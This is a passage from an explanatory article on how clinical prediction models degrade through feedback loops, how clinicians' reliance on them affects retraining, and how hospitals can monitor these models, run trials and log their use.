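They conclude that AUC is a misleading way to compare deployed models, but this doesn't hold for every model they tested. When they updated a random forest (an average of many decision trees) every year, feedback lowered its AUC below that of a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. Without feedback, yearly updates worked much better than never updating. A falling AUC can reveal harm from feedback in some models, provided developers have test patients whose care the model didn't influence.

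The choice of training data made a large difference. The FPR rose fastest when the researchers adjusted the model using only the newest batch, and refitting it on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. Updates that kept the original training data did best, since the older records still included similar patients who survived. This conflicts with earlier advice, based on the same hospital's records, to refit on the past year because that helped the model adapt quickly to a new record system in 2008. A hospital that retrains on recent data to cope with new software could therefore worsen the effects of reliance.

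### Partial trust and changing trust

Adam and colleagues also tested constant values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9. Partial trust slowed the rise in FPR in random forests and in XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another. Varying the clinicians' own FPR from 1% to 20% had little effect compared with the model's FPR.

They then let trust respond to the model's errors:

γ(*t*) = 1 − FPR(*t* − 1)

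A model with an FPR of 20% gets a γ of 0.8. If its FPR rises to 40%, γ falls to 0.6, so a smaller share of its false alarms lead to deaths that enter the next round of training data. In the simplified calculation above, this rule would keep the FPR from rising above about 39%.

The rule helped with XGBoost but not with the random forest. The researchers calculated the FPR for the rule on the original training data, whose labels were still clean. The random forest's threshold rose quickly as they tried to hold its FPR at 20% on all the data collected so far. It therefore flagged fewer patients in the original data, so its FPR there fell and the rule increased trust. XGBoost's threshold stayed fairly steady, so its FPR on the original data rose as the model deteriorated, and trust fell as intended.

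Clinicians on a ward couldn't follow this rule, even with XGBoost, because they never see an FPR calculated from clean data. Suppose they start with a γ of 0.8. Of the 180 patients in the batch whom the model wrongly flagged, 144 die and 36 survive. The records then show 36 false alarms among 756 survivors, an FPR of 4.8%. Clinicians who applied the rule to those records would raise γ to 0.95. Adam and colleagues avoid this problem by using the clean data, but that makes their simulated clinicians much better informed than real ones.

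Some researchers present conditional trust as the more realistic assumption, citing Yin and colleagues' finding that people respond to the accuracy they observe. But the participants in that experiment were lay people, and they saw correct answers that the model had not changed. In the recovery experiments, physicians' own prescribing affected the results they saw, and they kept believing worthless labels.

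### Choosing a less vulnerable model

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined what developers can do if they can't control clinicians' trust. They define error amplification as the deterioration of a model caused by updating it on data that its own predictions have corrupted. Most of the experiments assumed the worst case, in which every false positive is recorded as a death.

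Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. On the intensive care data, this threshold had an initial false positive rate (FPR) of 19%. A stricter threshold, with an FPR of 9%, performed slightly worse at first but better on average after 2002. Even a low FPR can distort the data if the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a condition, an FPR of 1% could roughly double the number of recorded cases.

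Simpler models were also safer when the initial false positive rate was 20%. The researchers compared neural networks with up to four hidden layers. Networks with more layers can fit more complicated patterns, including those in the previous model's mistakes.

An experiment on partial reliance compared two models. One had an FPR of 20%, and half of its false positives altered the labels. The other had an FPR of 10%, and all of its false positives did. Both altered about the same number of labels at the first update, but the first model's performance declined less. A random half of its errors had been corrected, so every type of patient it wrongly flagged still included some recorded as survivors. The second model had a stricter threshold, and the patients it was most confidently wrong about were all recorded as deaths.

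This suggests that clinicians who reject some errors protect the next model more than the number of rejections would indicate. But real clinicians don't reject errors at random. They are more likely to accept a wrong prediction when the patient also looks very ill to them, so a whole group of such patients could be recorded as deaths, much as with the stricter threshold.

### Discarding suspect deaths

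Developers who suspect that a model has influenced its own training data can leave out some of the records. Adam and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the 2020 paper. With a γ of 1, the batch of 1,000 has 280 recorded deaths, 180 more than expected.

- **Drop every flagged patient.** This removes all 180 altered labels, but also the 60 deaths that the model predicted correctly. The only deaths left in the batch are the 40 it missed.
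- **Drop the excess at random.** The developers remove 180 of the 280 recorded deaths. On average, they remove 116 altered labels and 64 unaltered ones, so 64 of the remaining 100 deaths still have altered labels.
- **Drop the least confident predictions.** The developers remove flagged patients whose predicted risk was only just above the threshold, on the assumption that these are the likeliest mistakes.

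Adam and colleagues compared the methods with an ideal one that dropped exactly the altered labels. Dropping every flagged patient came closest to it, and dropping deaths at random was nearly as good. Dropping the least confident predictions did worse than dropping deaths at random. That method assumes a well-calibrated model and patients who haven't changed for other reasons, and the researchers suspect that these assumptions failed.

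The success of the crudest method is hard to interpret. In an appendix, Adam and colleagues report that dropping flagged patients raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so part of the method's advantage may be unrelated to altered labels. They describe the result as highly dependent on the data. Random removal also requires developers to know how many patients would have died without the model, and an epidemic could raise mortality for reasons unrelated to the model.

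They also suggest detecting the loop by testing whether the model's sensitivity has risen significantly since deployment. In the example, the model originally flagged 60 of 100 deaths. After a batch with a γ of 1, it has flagged 240 of 280, so its sensitivity has risen from 60% to 86%. Most hospitals would be pleased with that improvement, and few would think to investigate it.

### When a successful warning makes the danger look smaller

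The opposite error occurs when doctors respond to a correct prediction by preventing the outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* uses the term "naive updating" for replacing a model with one fitted to the latest records without accounting for the old model's influence. In one of its examples, a drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. A risk score identifies the danger, and doctors take patients off the drug. The next model is fitted to records of patients who were on the drug when the score was calculated but mostly stayed out of hospital, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

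With some invented numbers, we can follow the effect on patients. Suppose that 30% of patients on the drug will need emergency admission if they keep taking it, compared with 10% if they stop. Doctors stop the drug more often when the predicted risk is higher:

| Round | Predicted risk for patients on the drug | Doctors stop the drug for | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 14% |
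| 2 | 14% | 20% | 26% |

In the first round, the prediction is correct for patients who keep taking the drug, and doctors use it to prevent more than half of the admissions. The retrained model predicts a risk of 14%, which accurately describes the first round. But doctors then leave most patients on the drug, and 120 more patients in every 1,000 are admitted than if the hospital had kept the old model.

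The third model will be trained on data from the second round and predict 26%. If the doctors' response changes in proportion to the predicted risk, admissions will be 17% in the third round and 24% in the fourth, and will eventually settle at about 21%. The model is then stable in the sense used in performative prediction, but patients would be better off with the first model.

The paper proves a more general result. Let *h*(ρ) be the risk that patients have after doctors respond to a predicted risk of ρ. If developers estimate this perfectly each time, the next prediction is:

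next ρ = *h*(ρ)

Higher predictions lead to more treatment and therefore lower risk, so *h* slopes downwards and has one value at which the predicted and actual risks agree. If raising the prediction by one percentage point near that value lowers the actual risk by one point or more, the predictions end up alternating between two values, unless they begin exactly where the risks agree. In the drug example, a one-point rise lowers the actual risk by 0.75 points, so the swings shrink. If doctors instead stopped the drug for exactly those patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the predictions would alternate between 30% and 10% forever.

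Naive updating can also make a better modelling method look worse. In an artificial example, the paper compares a crude model that gives only two possible risks with a logistic regression model. Without interventions, the crude model's average error is 12.4 percentage points and the logistic model's is 5.6. But if doctors act on the crude model and developers then fit the logistic model to the resulting data, its average error rises to 19.7 points. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 might go back to the crude model, even though the interventions caused the difference.

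These results assume that developers use only the latest records and know each patient's condition only as it was before doctors intervened. If the records also showed which patients had stopped the drug, developers could compare them with those who had continued. The general theorem also assumes that each round has new patients of the same kind and that doctors always respond the same way to a given score. But a doctor who remembers the first model's warning would probably keep stopping the drug whatever the second model predicted.

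### Opposite errors in the same records

In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a high prediction leads to more deaths, which lead to still higher predictions. The error therefore tends to grow, and retraining puts more patients at risk of losing treatment. In the drug example, a high prediction leads to fewer admissions, which lower the next prediction, so the error partly reverses. Retraining then puts patients at risk of missing the extra care that had been protecting them, and patients are harmed whenever the predicted risk is too low.

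The two errors can also occur together, since one doctor may respond to a predicted death with more intensive treatment and another with palliative care. In the earlier batch of 1,000, the model correctly flagged 60 patients and wrongly flagged 180. If extra treatment saves 30 of the 60, and 30 of the 180 die after losing treatment, there are still 100 recorded deaths. The model flagged 60 of those patients and 180 of the 900 survivors. Mortality, sensitivity and FPR are therefore unchanged, even though 60 patients had a different outcome because of the model.

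Neither the test for a rise in sensitivity nor a count of excess deaths would detect anything in this case. But a retrained model could still change a great deal if the patients who were saved differed from those who died. If most of the patients saved were young and most who lost treatment were old, the next model would underestimate risk for the young and overestimate it for the old.

### How much performance do models lose?

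Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much prevented outcomes damage models in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), the final version of which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the simulation covered 130,000 critical care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Boston hospital whose records Adam and colleagues had used.

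Vaid and colleagues varied two rates. The intervention rate is the share of a model's correct warnings that lead clinicians to change the patient's care. The effective intervention rate is the share that lead to a change that prevents the outcome. If clinicians act on 40% of correct warnings and treatment prevents death in a quarter of those cases, the effective rate is 10%. The researchers tested rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%.

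The simulations covered three situations. In the first, a hospital repeatedly retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care. In the second, it used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, then developed a new mortality model from the resulting records. In the third, it used a kidney injury model and a mortality model at the same time. The published losses in the table come from ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), and the losses at particular rates come from the 2022 preprint.

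| Situation | Published loss | Loss at a low rate | Loss at a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained mortality model | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining | 20% of specificity, averaged over all retrainings (effective rate 5%) | 31% (effective rate 50%) |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | 8–15% of specificity | 8% of specificity (effective rate 5%) | 14.5% (effective rate 50%) |
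| Two models together | 1–28% of effective accuracy | 2% or less (intervention rate 10%) | 25% for kidney injury, 28% for death (intervention rate 75%) |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag, or 100% minus the FPR. The percentages are relative losses. At the 5% rate, for example, the retrained model's average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, so its FPR rose from 40% to 52%. The researchers adjusted the threshold after each update to keep sensitivity at 90%, so a worse model produced more false alarms.

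The largest loss from retraining in the preprint was a 39% fall in specificity, after one retraining at the lowest effective rate, 5%. But specificity in that period would have been only 0.44 even without the model's influence. Vaid and colleagues also mention large fluctuations between periods, so the averages are a better guide to the typical loss.

They also claim that the loss is directly proportional to how much clinicians use the model and how well it works. Their averages don't support this, because a tenfold increase in the effective rate raised the loss only from 20% to 31%. Most of the loss was already present when just one correct warning in 20 prevented a death.

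Part of the reason may be that the main results also assume that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly considered safe die because clinicians pay them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. An effective rate of 5% prevents 4 or 5 deaths, while this neglect adds 5 or 6 among the 540 unflagged patients who would otherwise have survived. The added deaths especially damage specificity, because the model rated these patients as low-risk and developers must lower the threshold a long way to catch them. The comparison at a rate of zero represents laboratory conditions, so it presumably includes no neglect. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining can harm a model even without neglect, but the losses in the table shouldn't be attributed to prevented deaths alone.

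### One model's effect on another

Vaid and colleagues' results for different models matter because a hospital could cause the problem without retraining anything. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also prevents some deaths. In the data used to train the new mortality model, 404 of 1,074 deaths occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The kidney model's influence changed 18 of these deaths to survivals at an effective rate of 5%, and 185 at a rate of 50%.

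The new mortality model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, while its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Developers who relied on the AUC might think little had changed, but clinicians would get more false alarms. The kidney model's effect might also go unnoticed, because nobody had used the mortality model before.

In the simulation, clinicians using both models acted on the predictions in random order. Once they had acted on one model's prediction for a patient, the other model's prediction counted as invalid, because treatment had changed the patient's condition. Effective accuracy, the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct, hardly changed at an intervention rate of 10%. At 75%, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

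That measure probably exaggerates the problem. A patient may still be at high risk of death after a doctor gives her fluids to protect her kidneys, so the older prediction may remain useful. The problem is also temporary, unlike damage to training data, and the hospital can calculate a new prediction after each change in treatment if it has new measurements.

Vaid and colleagues tried correcting the training data by either adding a feature that showed whether clinicians had acted on an earlier prediction or removing the patients for whom they had. Neither correction fully restored the retrained model's specificity or noticeably helped the new mortality model at high effective rates. These results are less encouraging than those Adam and colleagues got by discarding suspect deaths. Findings also conflict on which models to choose. XGBoost did better than a simpler linear model in Vaid and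 colleagues' simulations, but Adam and colleagues favoured simpler models in their 2022 paper.

### Do the simulated clinicians resemble real ones?

Vaid and colleagues criticise the earlier feedback simulations for assuming that clinicians neglect patients to an unrealistic degree and rigidly follow wrong predictions. The criticism is fair for the extreme cases. If every false positive became a death, mortality in the batch of 1,000 would rise from 10% to 28%, and any intensive care unit would notice and stop using the model. Adam and colleagues describe their 2020 work as a worst-case analysis.

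With a more believable γ of 0.05, nine extra patients in the batch would die, but in the simplified calculation the false positive rate would eventually rise only from 20% to about 21%. A small γ could therefore kill patients while barely affecting the next model, so evidence that retraining is harmless wouldn't show that the model is safe to use.

The assumption that only false positives alter labels suits a choice between intensive and palliative care, but not every clinical task. When a radiologist copies a model's diagnosis into her report, she may copy its false negatives as well as its false positives. The 2022 paper notes that its results would be the same in reverse if only false negatives altered labels. If both kinds of error altered labels, the next model would learn to repeat its predecessor's answers, and its false positive rate might not rise at all. Copied labels may be a more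 realistic example of error amplification than deaths from palliative care, since they require only that a clinician accept a wrong answer.

All of these studies also assume clinicians' responses instead of estimating them from behaviour. Adam and colleagues use a random draw to decide whether each false positive alters a label, and Vaid and colleagues fix the share of correct warnings that clinicians act on. The drug example uses a fixed response to each predicted risk. But on a real ward, reliance on the model differs between colleagues and between shifts, and it can change over the months between retrainings.

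A more realistic study comes from St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which introduced CHARTwatch in October 2020 to predict when patients on medical wards would deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and chart reviews to study clinicians' responses to 100 consecutive alerts, and reported the results in a conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

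The researchers then simulated retraining with a range of values based partly on these observations. The setting closest to CHARTwatch had an effective intervention rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%. The AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes accumulated. Removing flagged patients who had not deteriorated from the retraining data seemed to help, because the alert might have prevented their deterioration.

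This is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, whose model's AUC fell by 9.5% (from 0.82 to 0.74) after one retraining at an effective rate of only 5%. The studies used different patients, outcomes and models, so the better-informed estimate for CHARTwatch doesn't prove the larger one wrong. The poster's main result is also an AUC, which can change little even when specificity falls considerably, as Vaid and colleagues found.

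Even in Toronto, the effective rate was hard to establish, because charts don't show what would have happened without the alert. The 36 alerts that clinicians had already expected may have changed nothing. The study also covered clinicians' responses to a single run of alerts, and each simulation used a fixed effective rate, so the results don't show what happens if retraining makes the alerts worse and clinicians then start to ignore them.

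Hospitals could make a better simulation possible by collecting records of alert responses, like those from TREWS. Researchers could use these records to estimate how each clinician's response depends on the patient, the workload and the clinician's previous alerts, then let those responses change as the simulated model is retrained. They would still have to estimate how many outcomes the responses prevented, but they would no longer have to guess how often clinicians follow the model.

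## How can performance be measured while reliance is changing?

If more of a model's warnings are false this year than last, the model may have got worse, or clinicians may have started to prevent more of the outcomes it predicts. A hospital can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because clinicians' reliance on the model may change from month to month. Researchers have proposed monitoring only patients who receive usual care, randomising who gets predictions, and recording how clinicians respond to each prediction.

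### Why untreated patients are a selected group

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. After seeing the prediction, a clinician decides whether to book the patient an early follow-up appointment. If the appointments work and clinicians book them mainly for high-risk patients, the model's recorded PPV will be too low, as in the earlier example of prevented events. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted, will be too high, because clinicians also book appointments for some unflagged patients.

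Performance can be measured only on patients without an appointment, because the prediction hasn't altered their outcomes, but few of them are at high risk, and there will be even fewer if clinicians come to trust the model more. Suppose that every year 500 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 500 have a predicted risk of 60%, and both predictions are exactly right for patients without an appointment. The model classifies the second group as future readmissions.

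| | No appointment, 10% risk | No appointment, 60% risk | Share the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 | 400 | 25% |
| Year 2, after trust has risen | 450 | 100 | 15% |

The model would seem to have improved a great deal, even though only the clinicians' behaviour changed.

Statisticians often correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who are underrepresented in the data. In year 2, clinicians left one in five high-risk patients without an appointment, so each of those patients would count five times. Feng and colleagues doubt that this would work well for monitoring, because the right weights change as trust changes and aren't known in advance. The weights can also become very large. If only five of the 500 high-risk patients went without an appointment, each would count 100 times, and one unusual patient could set off an alarm.

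### Two conditions for monitoring usual care

Feng and colleagues (2022) avoid weights by measuring how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk among patients under usual care. In the example above, these rates are 10% and 60% in both years, so the change in trust causes no alarm. They show that this comparison is valid if either of two conditions holds.

The first requirement is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who get extra treatment must be as likely as the others to have the outcome if they received usual care. If clinicians also consider something in the record, such as age, the hospital can compare patients with the same predicted risk and the same age.

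This condition fails if doctors respond to something the record leaves out. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 50%. Half look unwell, and 70% of them would have the event under usual care. The other half look well, and 30% of them would. If doctors treat everyone who looks unwell, the event rate among untreated patients is 30%, so a correct prediction of 50% appears far too high.

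The second condition, time-constant selection bias, allows such a gap as long as it stays constant. Here the gap is 20 percentage points. If the true risk in both halves rises by 10 points, the event rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 40%, and the hospital can detect the rise even though its starting estimate is wrong. But if the true risk stays the same and the doctors begin to treat only half of the patients who look unwell, the rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 43%, and the hospital may blame the model for a rise caused by the doctors' choices.

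Reliance can still change without breaking the second condition. For example, doctors might always treat the patients who look unwell and use the prediction only to decide how many of the others to treat. Every untreated patient would then have looked well, however much the doctors trusted the model. A constant gap is less plausible if growing trust leads doctors to stop acting on their own impressions.

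The method also requires the hospital to keep the patients it uses to update the model separate from those it uses for monitoring.

### A cumulative-sum chart

Even if one of the conditions holds, a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a run of unexpected outcomes is more than bad luck. Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small differences until they are too large to be plausible as chance. In a simplified form, it works like this:

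1. The hospital uses an initial group of patients to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk.
2. For each new patient under usual care, it subtracts the expected probability from the actual outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). With an expected probability of 20%, an event gives +0.8 and no event gives −0.2.
3. It adds up these differences from every possible starting date to the present, and plots the largest total, ignoring the sign. Trying every starting date matters because nobody knows when a change began.
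4. It simulates many sets of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and sets a limit that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, would ever cross.
5. If the real total crosses the limit, the chart raises an alarm and a team looks for the cause.

If the risk in one group rises from 20% to 40%, each patient adds 0.2 to the sum on average, so the sum reaches about 10 after 50 patients. Without a change in risk, it would usually be within 6 of zero at that point.

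Feng and colleagues tried the chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic. They counted patients as having had extra treatment if they received at least two anti-sickness drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with the limit set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year.

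The pandemic makes a real change likely, but the chart couldn't show its cause. Feng and colleagues mention several possible causes, including new practices for giving the drugs, a different mix of patients and the effects of Covid-19 on patients' health. The example also can't show how well the chart works when reliance changes, because nobody was using this model's predictions to treat patients.

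### How trust can delay an alarm

Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians with three levels of trust in a model's predictions. Clinicians with no trust gave treatment independently of the prediction. The middle group gave treatment in proportion to predicted risk, so that 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% received it. Clinicians with too much trust treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody with a lower one.

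When risks shifted most at both ends of the scale, clinicians' trust had little effect on how soon the chart raised an alarm, and more trust may even have shortened the delay. Patients with low predicted risks still went untreated, so the chart could detect the change in them. When the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, greater trust delayed the alarm substantially.

The chart takes longer to detect a change when clinicians treat more of the high-risk patients. Suppose 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% arrive each month, and the chart needs 100 of them under usual care to detect a change. If clinicians ignore the model and treat half of all patients, 50 a month remain under usual care, and detection takes two months. If they treat in proportion to predicted risk, 20 a month remain, and detection takes five months. If they treat 98% of these patients, only two a month remain,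 and detection takes more than four years. The hospital would then have almost no data to show whether the model was seriously wrong about the patients for whom clinicians rely on it most.

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens if the second condition fails. In the worst case, clinicians gave more weight to an unrecorded risk factor at the exact moment the model deteriorated, and the chart's power to detect the change dropped by 30%. They consider this unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But clinicians might notice the deterioration a little later, and in the simulations, such a delayed change in behaviour still delayed some alarms.

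For high-risk patients, Feng and colleagues suggest warning clinicians against over-reliance, or randomly withholding the model's recommendation from some patients where this is ethical. Withholding a prediction is easier to defend than withholding treatment, since the clinician can still treat anyone who seems to need it.

### What should raise an alarm?

The later paper by Feng and colleagues compares three standards that a hospital could set for the readmission model. The simplest requires the model's average PPV and negative predictive value to stay above chosen thresholds. This is easy to explain, but an average can hide a decline in one group. The average PPV could stay at 50% while the PPV for men rises to 60% and the PPV for women falls to 40%.

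A stricter standard applies thresholds to each subgroup. This can reveal the change for women, but the hospital needs enough patients in each subgroup, and more comparisons raise the risk of false alarms. The strictest standard requires that predicted risks not be too extreme, by more than a small tolerance, for any kind of patient. This standard is the most sensitive to change, but an alarm may concern a tiny group or a fault the model had from the start.

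The choice depends partly on what monitoring is for. A hospital that wants an accurate annual figure can wait for one, but if it wants to limit how many patients are exposed to a faulty model, it needs early warning and must accept more false alarms.

Clinicians' use of the model can also affect monitoring before anyone gets treatment. They may consult it only for difficult cases, or too early in a hospital stay. The label itself may depend on the prediction if emergency doctors are quicker to readmit someone whom the model previously rated as high-risk. A chart that corrects only for treatment would miss these problems. (Feng and colleagues now write "interfering" medical interventions instead of "confounding" ones, because strictly speaking the prediction doesn't confound the relation between treatment and outcome.)

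### Three rules for clinicians' responsiveness

A randomised trial seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because chance decides who gets a prediction. But the design of the trial can itself change how clinicians respond. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, define responsiveness as the probability that a decision maker follows a recommendation that differs from what she would otherwise have done. This is close to the measure of reliance in experiments that record a first answer. They propose three rules for how it changes:

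- It rises with the share of cases in which she sees a prediction, because people like to decide in a consistent way and may ignore a tool that they have only some of the time.
- It falls as she sees more high-risk flags, because she has limited capacity to act on them.
- It falls as she sees more errors.

For the error rule, responsiveness to the next patient after the first *i* patients is:

*J*ᵢ₊₁ = *b* − *f*( (1/*i*) Σ *Z*ₘ · 1{*Ŷ*ₘ ≠ *Y*ₘ} )

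The sum covers patients 1 to *i*. *Z*ₘ is 1 if the clinician saw a prediction for patient *m* and 0 if not, and the last term is 1 if the prediction *Ŷ*ₘ differed from the outcome *Y*ₘ. The clinician's starting responsiveness is *b*, and the increasing function *f* determines how much errors reduce it.

We can use invented values to compare full deployment with a trial that shows predictions for half of each clinician's patients. In this example, the tool flags 25% of patients and is wrong about 25%.

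| Rule | Responsiveness | Half of patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.4 + 0.4 × share of patients with a prediction | 60% | 80% |
| High-risk flags | 0.8 − 0.8 × share of patients with a visible flag | 70% | 60% |
| Errors | 0.8 − 0.8 × share of patients with a visible error | 70% | 60% |

The trial would understate the tool's effect on decisions under the exposure rule and overstate it under the other two. The result for errors depends on a debatable choice by Raji and Liu, who divide the errors by all patients, including those without a prediction, so showing fewer predictions makes the tool seem more accurate. If a clinician instead judged the tool by the share of its predictions that were wrong, the error rate would be 25% in either case, and the trial would estimate the effect correctly.

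The error rule also applies only when clinicians learn each outcome before the next decision and treatment does not change that outcome. Raji and Liu acknowledge both limits, which rule out many sepsis alerts. The rule fits loss of trust better than alert fatigue, which they present it as an example of. The flag rule is closer to fatigue and is consistent with the finding that primary care doctors were less likely to accept each reminder when they received more per visit.

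### A trial that misses a real effect

In an extreme version of the exposure rule, clinicians respond to a tool only if they have seen its predictions for more than a threshold share of their patients, say 60%. Suppose they give a treatment to 20% of patients without the tool and would give it to 30% if they followed the tool.

A hospital runs a trial in which each clinician sees predictions for a random half of her patients. Since 50% is below the 60% threshold, she ignores the predictions and treats 20% of both groups. A few clinicians will see predictions for more than 60% of their patients by chance early on, but after 100 patients the probability of this is about 2%. The trial finds no effect, and the hospital abandons a tool that would have raised treatment to 30% in full use. If the trial had shown predictions for 70% of patients, it would have found the whole effect.

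Standard methods for analysing a trial assume that a patient's result depends on that patient's own group and not on anyone else's, which is called the stable unit treatment value assumption. Here it fails because patients share a clinician. Suppose a clinician acts on a prediction if she saw predictions for 70 of her previous 100 patients, but ignores it if she saw 50. Two patients whose predictions are both shown could then receive different care because of how earlier patients were assigned.

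Raji and Liu prove that the assumption fails whenever responsiveness depends on earlier assignments in this way and the tool sometimes disagrees with the decision maker. They also explain why an ordinary check can miss this failure. They use data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk score for even-numbered cases. The trial's researchers tested for spillover between cases and found no statistically significant effect. But they tested for effects of case order, and the judge would have seen scores for about half the cases in any order.

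The evidence for the rules is thin. Raji and Liu reassigned one judge's cases to simulated judges who obeyed the rules, and used the real judge's decisions as a stand-in for what she would have decided without the score. Changing how they divided the cases altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. How cases are divided could therefore matter a great deal if people behave as the rules assume. No clinicians took part, so the simulation doesn't test whether clinicians behave that way.

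### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

Raji and Liu propose randomising decision makers instead, so that some see predictions for all their cases and others for none. In the threshold example, the first group would treat 30% of patients and the second 20%, and that difference is the effect the hospital wants to know. Both Nairobi trials of AI Consult's automatic version randomised clinicians.

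Randomising clinicians makes sense when the question is what a tool will do in full use and each patient has one main clinician. On a hospital ward, several nurses and doctors may see the same alert or discuss it at handover, so randomising whole wards would be safer. Staff who move between wards can still take habits with them, just as the Nairobi clinicians' better notes reportedly influenced colleagues without the tool.

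Randomising clinicians or wards yields less information per patient, because patients of the same clinician or ward tend to resemble each other. With 20 wards of 200 patients and a modest correlation of 0.02 between patients on the same ward, 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 independent ones. Randomising patients is therefore still attractive for a tool that gives one-off advice and is unlikely to change a clinician's general habits.

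A trial can also combine the two by randomly assigning clinicians to see predictions for none, half or all of their patients, and randomly choosing which patients' predictions the middle group sees. Economists use similar designs to study, for example, how helping some job seekers affects others. If clinicians in the middle group followed a smaller share of the predictions they saw than clinicians who saw all of them, this would be direct evidence for the exposure rule. The trial would have to last long enough for trust to settle, since clinicians may respond differently in the twelfth month than in the first.

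### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before choosing a monitoring method, a hospital might want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak list a method intended to determine whether a deployed model or something external caused a change in incoming data. In *Actions Have Consequences* (July 2026), Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that can be run before anyone trains a model.

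Their method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, applies an existing technique called intervention testing. The researchers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then compare outcomes in the two groups with a chi-squared test, a standard check for differences between proportions. Because the predictions are random, the groups should be alike in every other way, so a large enough difference in outcomes means that the predictions influenced them. With a real model's predictions, the groups would differ from the start, because the model is meant to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

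If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as:

*N* = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.841. This formula is too optimistic for planning a study because it gives the sample size at which a typical result only just reaches that threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. The last column below gives the sample size for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, using a standard calculation.

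| Outcome rates | Minimum per group, from the formula | Per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 98 | about 200 |
| 20% and 18% | 2,956 | about 6,000 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on six public datasets, including breast cancer, diabetes and loan records. None of these had known effects of predictions, so they added simulated ones. In one version, a wrong prediction changed the outcome with a fixed probability, as in Adam and colleagues' simulation of deaths after palliative care. With a tenth of each dataset, the test reliably detected strong effects but often missed weak ones, especially in small datasets. It was also more consistent than watching for a rise in a deployed model's sensitivity, although Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild that method from its published description.

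Their only real data came from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated the position, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. This confirms that detecting tiny effects requires huge samples, but an item's position on a page isn't really a prediction, and the example has little to do with medicine.

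Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test doesn't account for delayed outcomes or unreliable labels, and that it can miss effects that differ between cases. If, as in the earlier example, predictions of death save 30 patients through closer attention and kill 30 others through lost treatment, the two groups being compared will have the same mortality and the test will detect no effect.

Giving doctors coin-toss predictions of sepsis would be dangerous if they believed them. If they knew how the predictions were made, they would ignore them, and the test would not measure the effect of a tool they trusted. A more ethical test would randomise whether doctors see a real prediction. This would measure the effect of showing this model's predictions to these doctors at their current level of reliance, so the hospital might have to repeat the test if reliance changed.

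### What to record

Monitoring and trials are easier to interpret if the hospital knows who saw each prediction and what they did about it. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that software creates every time a medical AI model runs. Its nine fields include the model version, the user, the inputs and outputs, and, where possible, outcomes and feedback.

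They used it in four projects in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the logs covered 212 patients and a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Laboratory testing increased after alerts, though some of those patients were probably getting sicker and would have had more tests anyway. The predicted risk also fell as the last laboratory result got older, even in patients who deteriorated within eight hours. If both findings hold generally, alerts could lead to tests that keep some patients' scores up to date, while the model underestimates the risk for patients who aren't tested.

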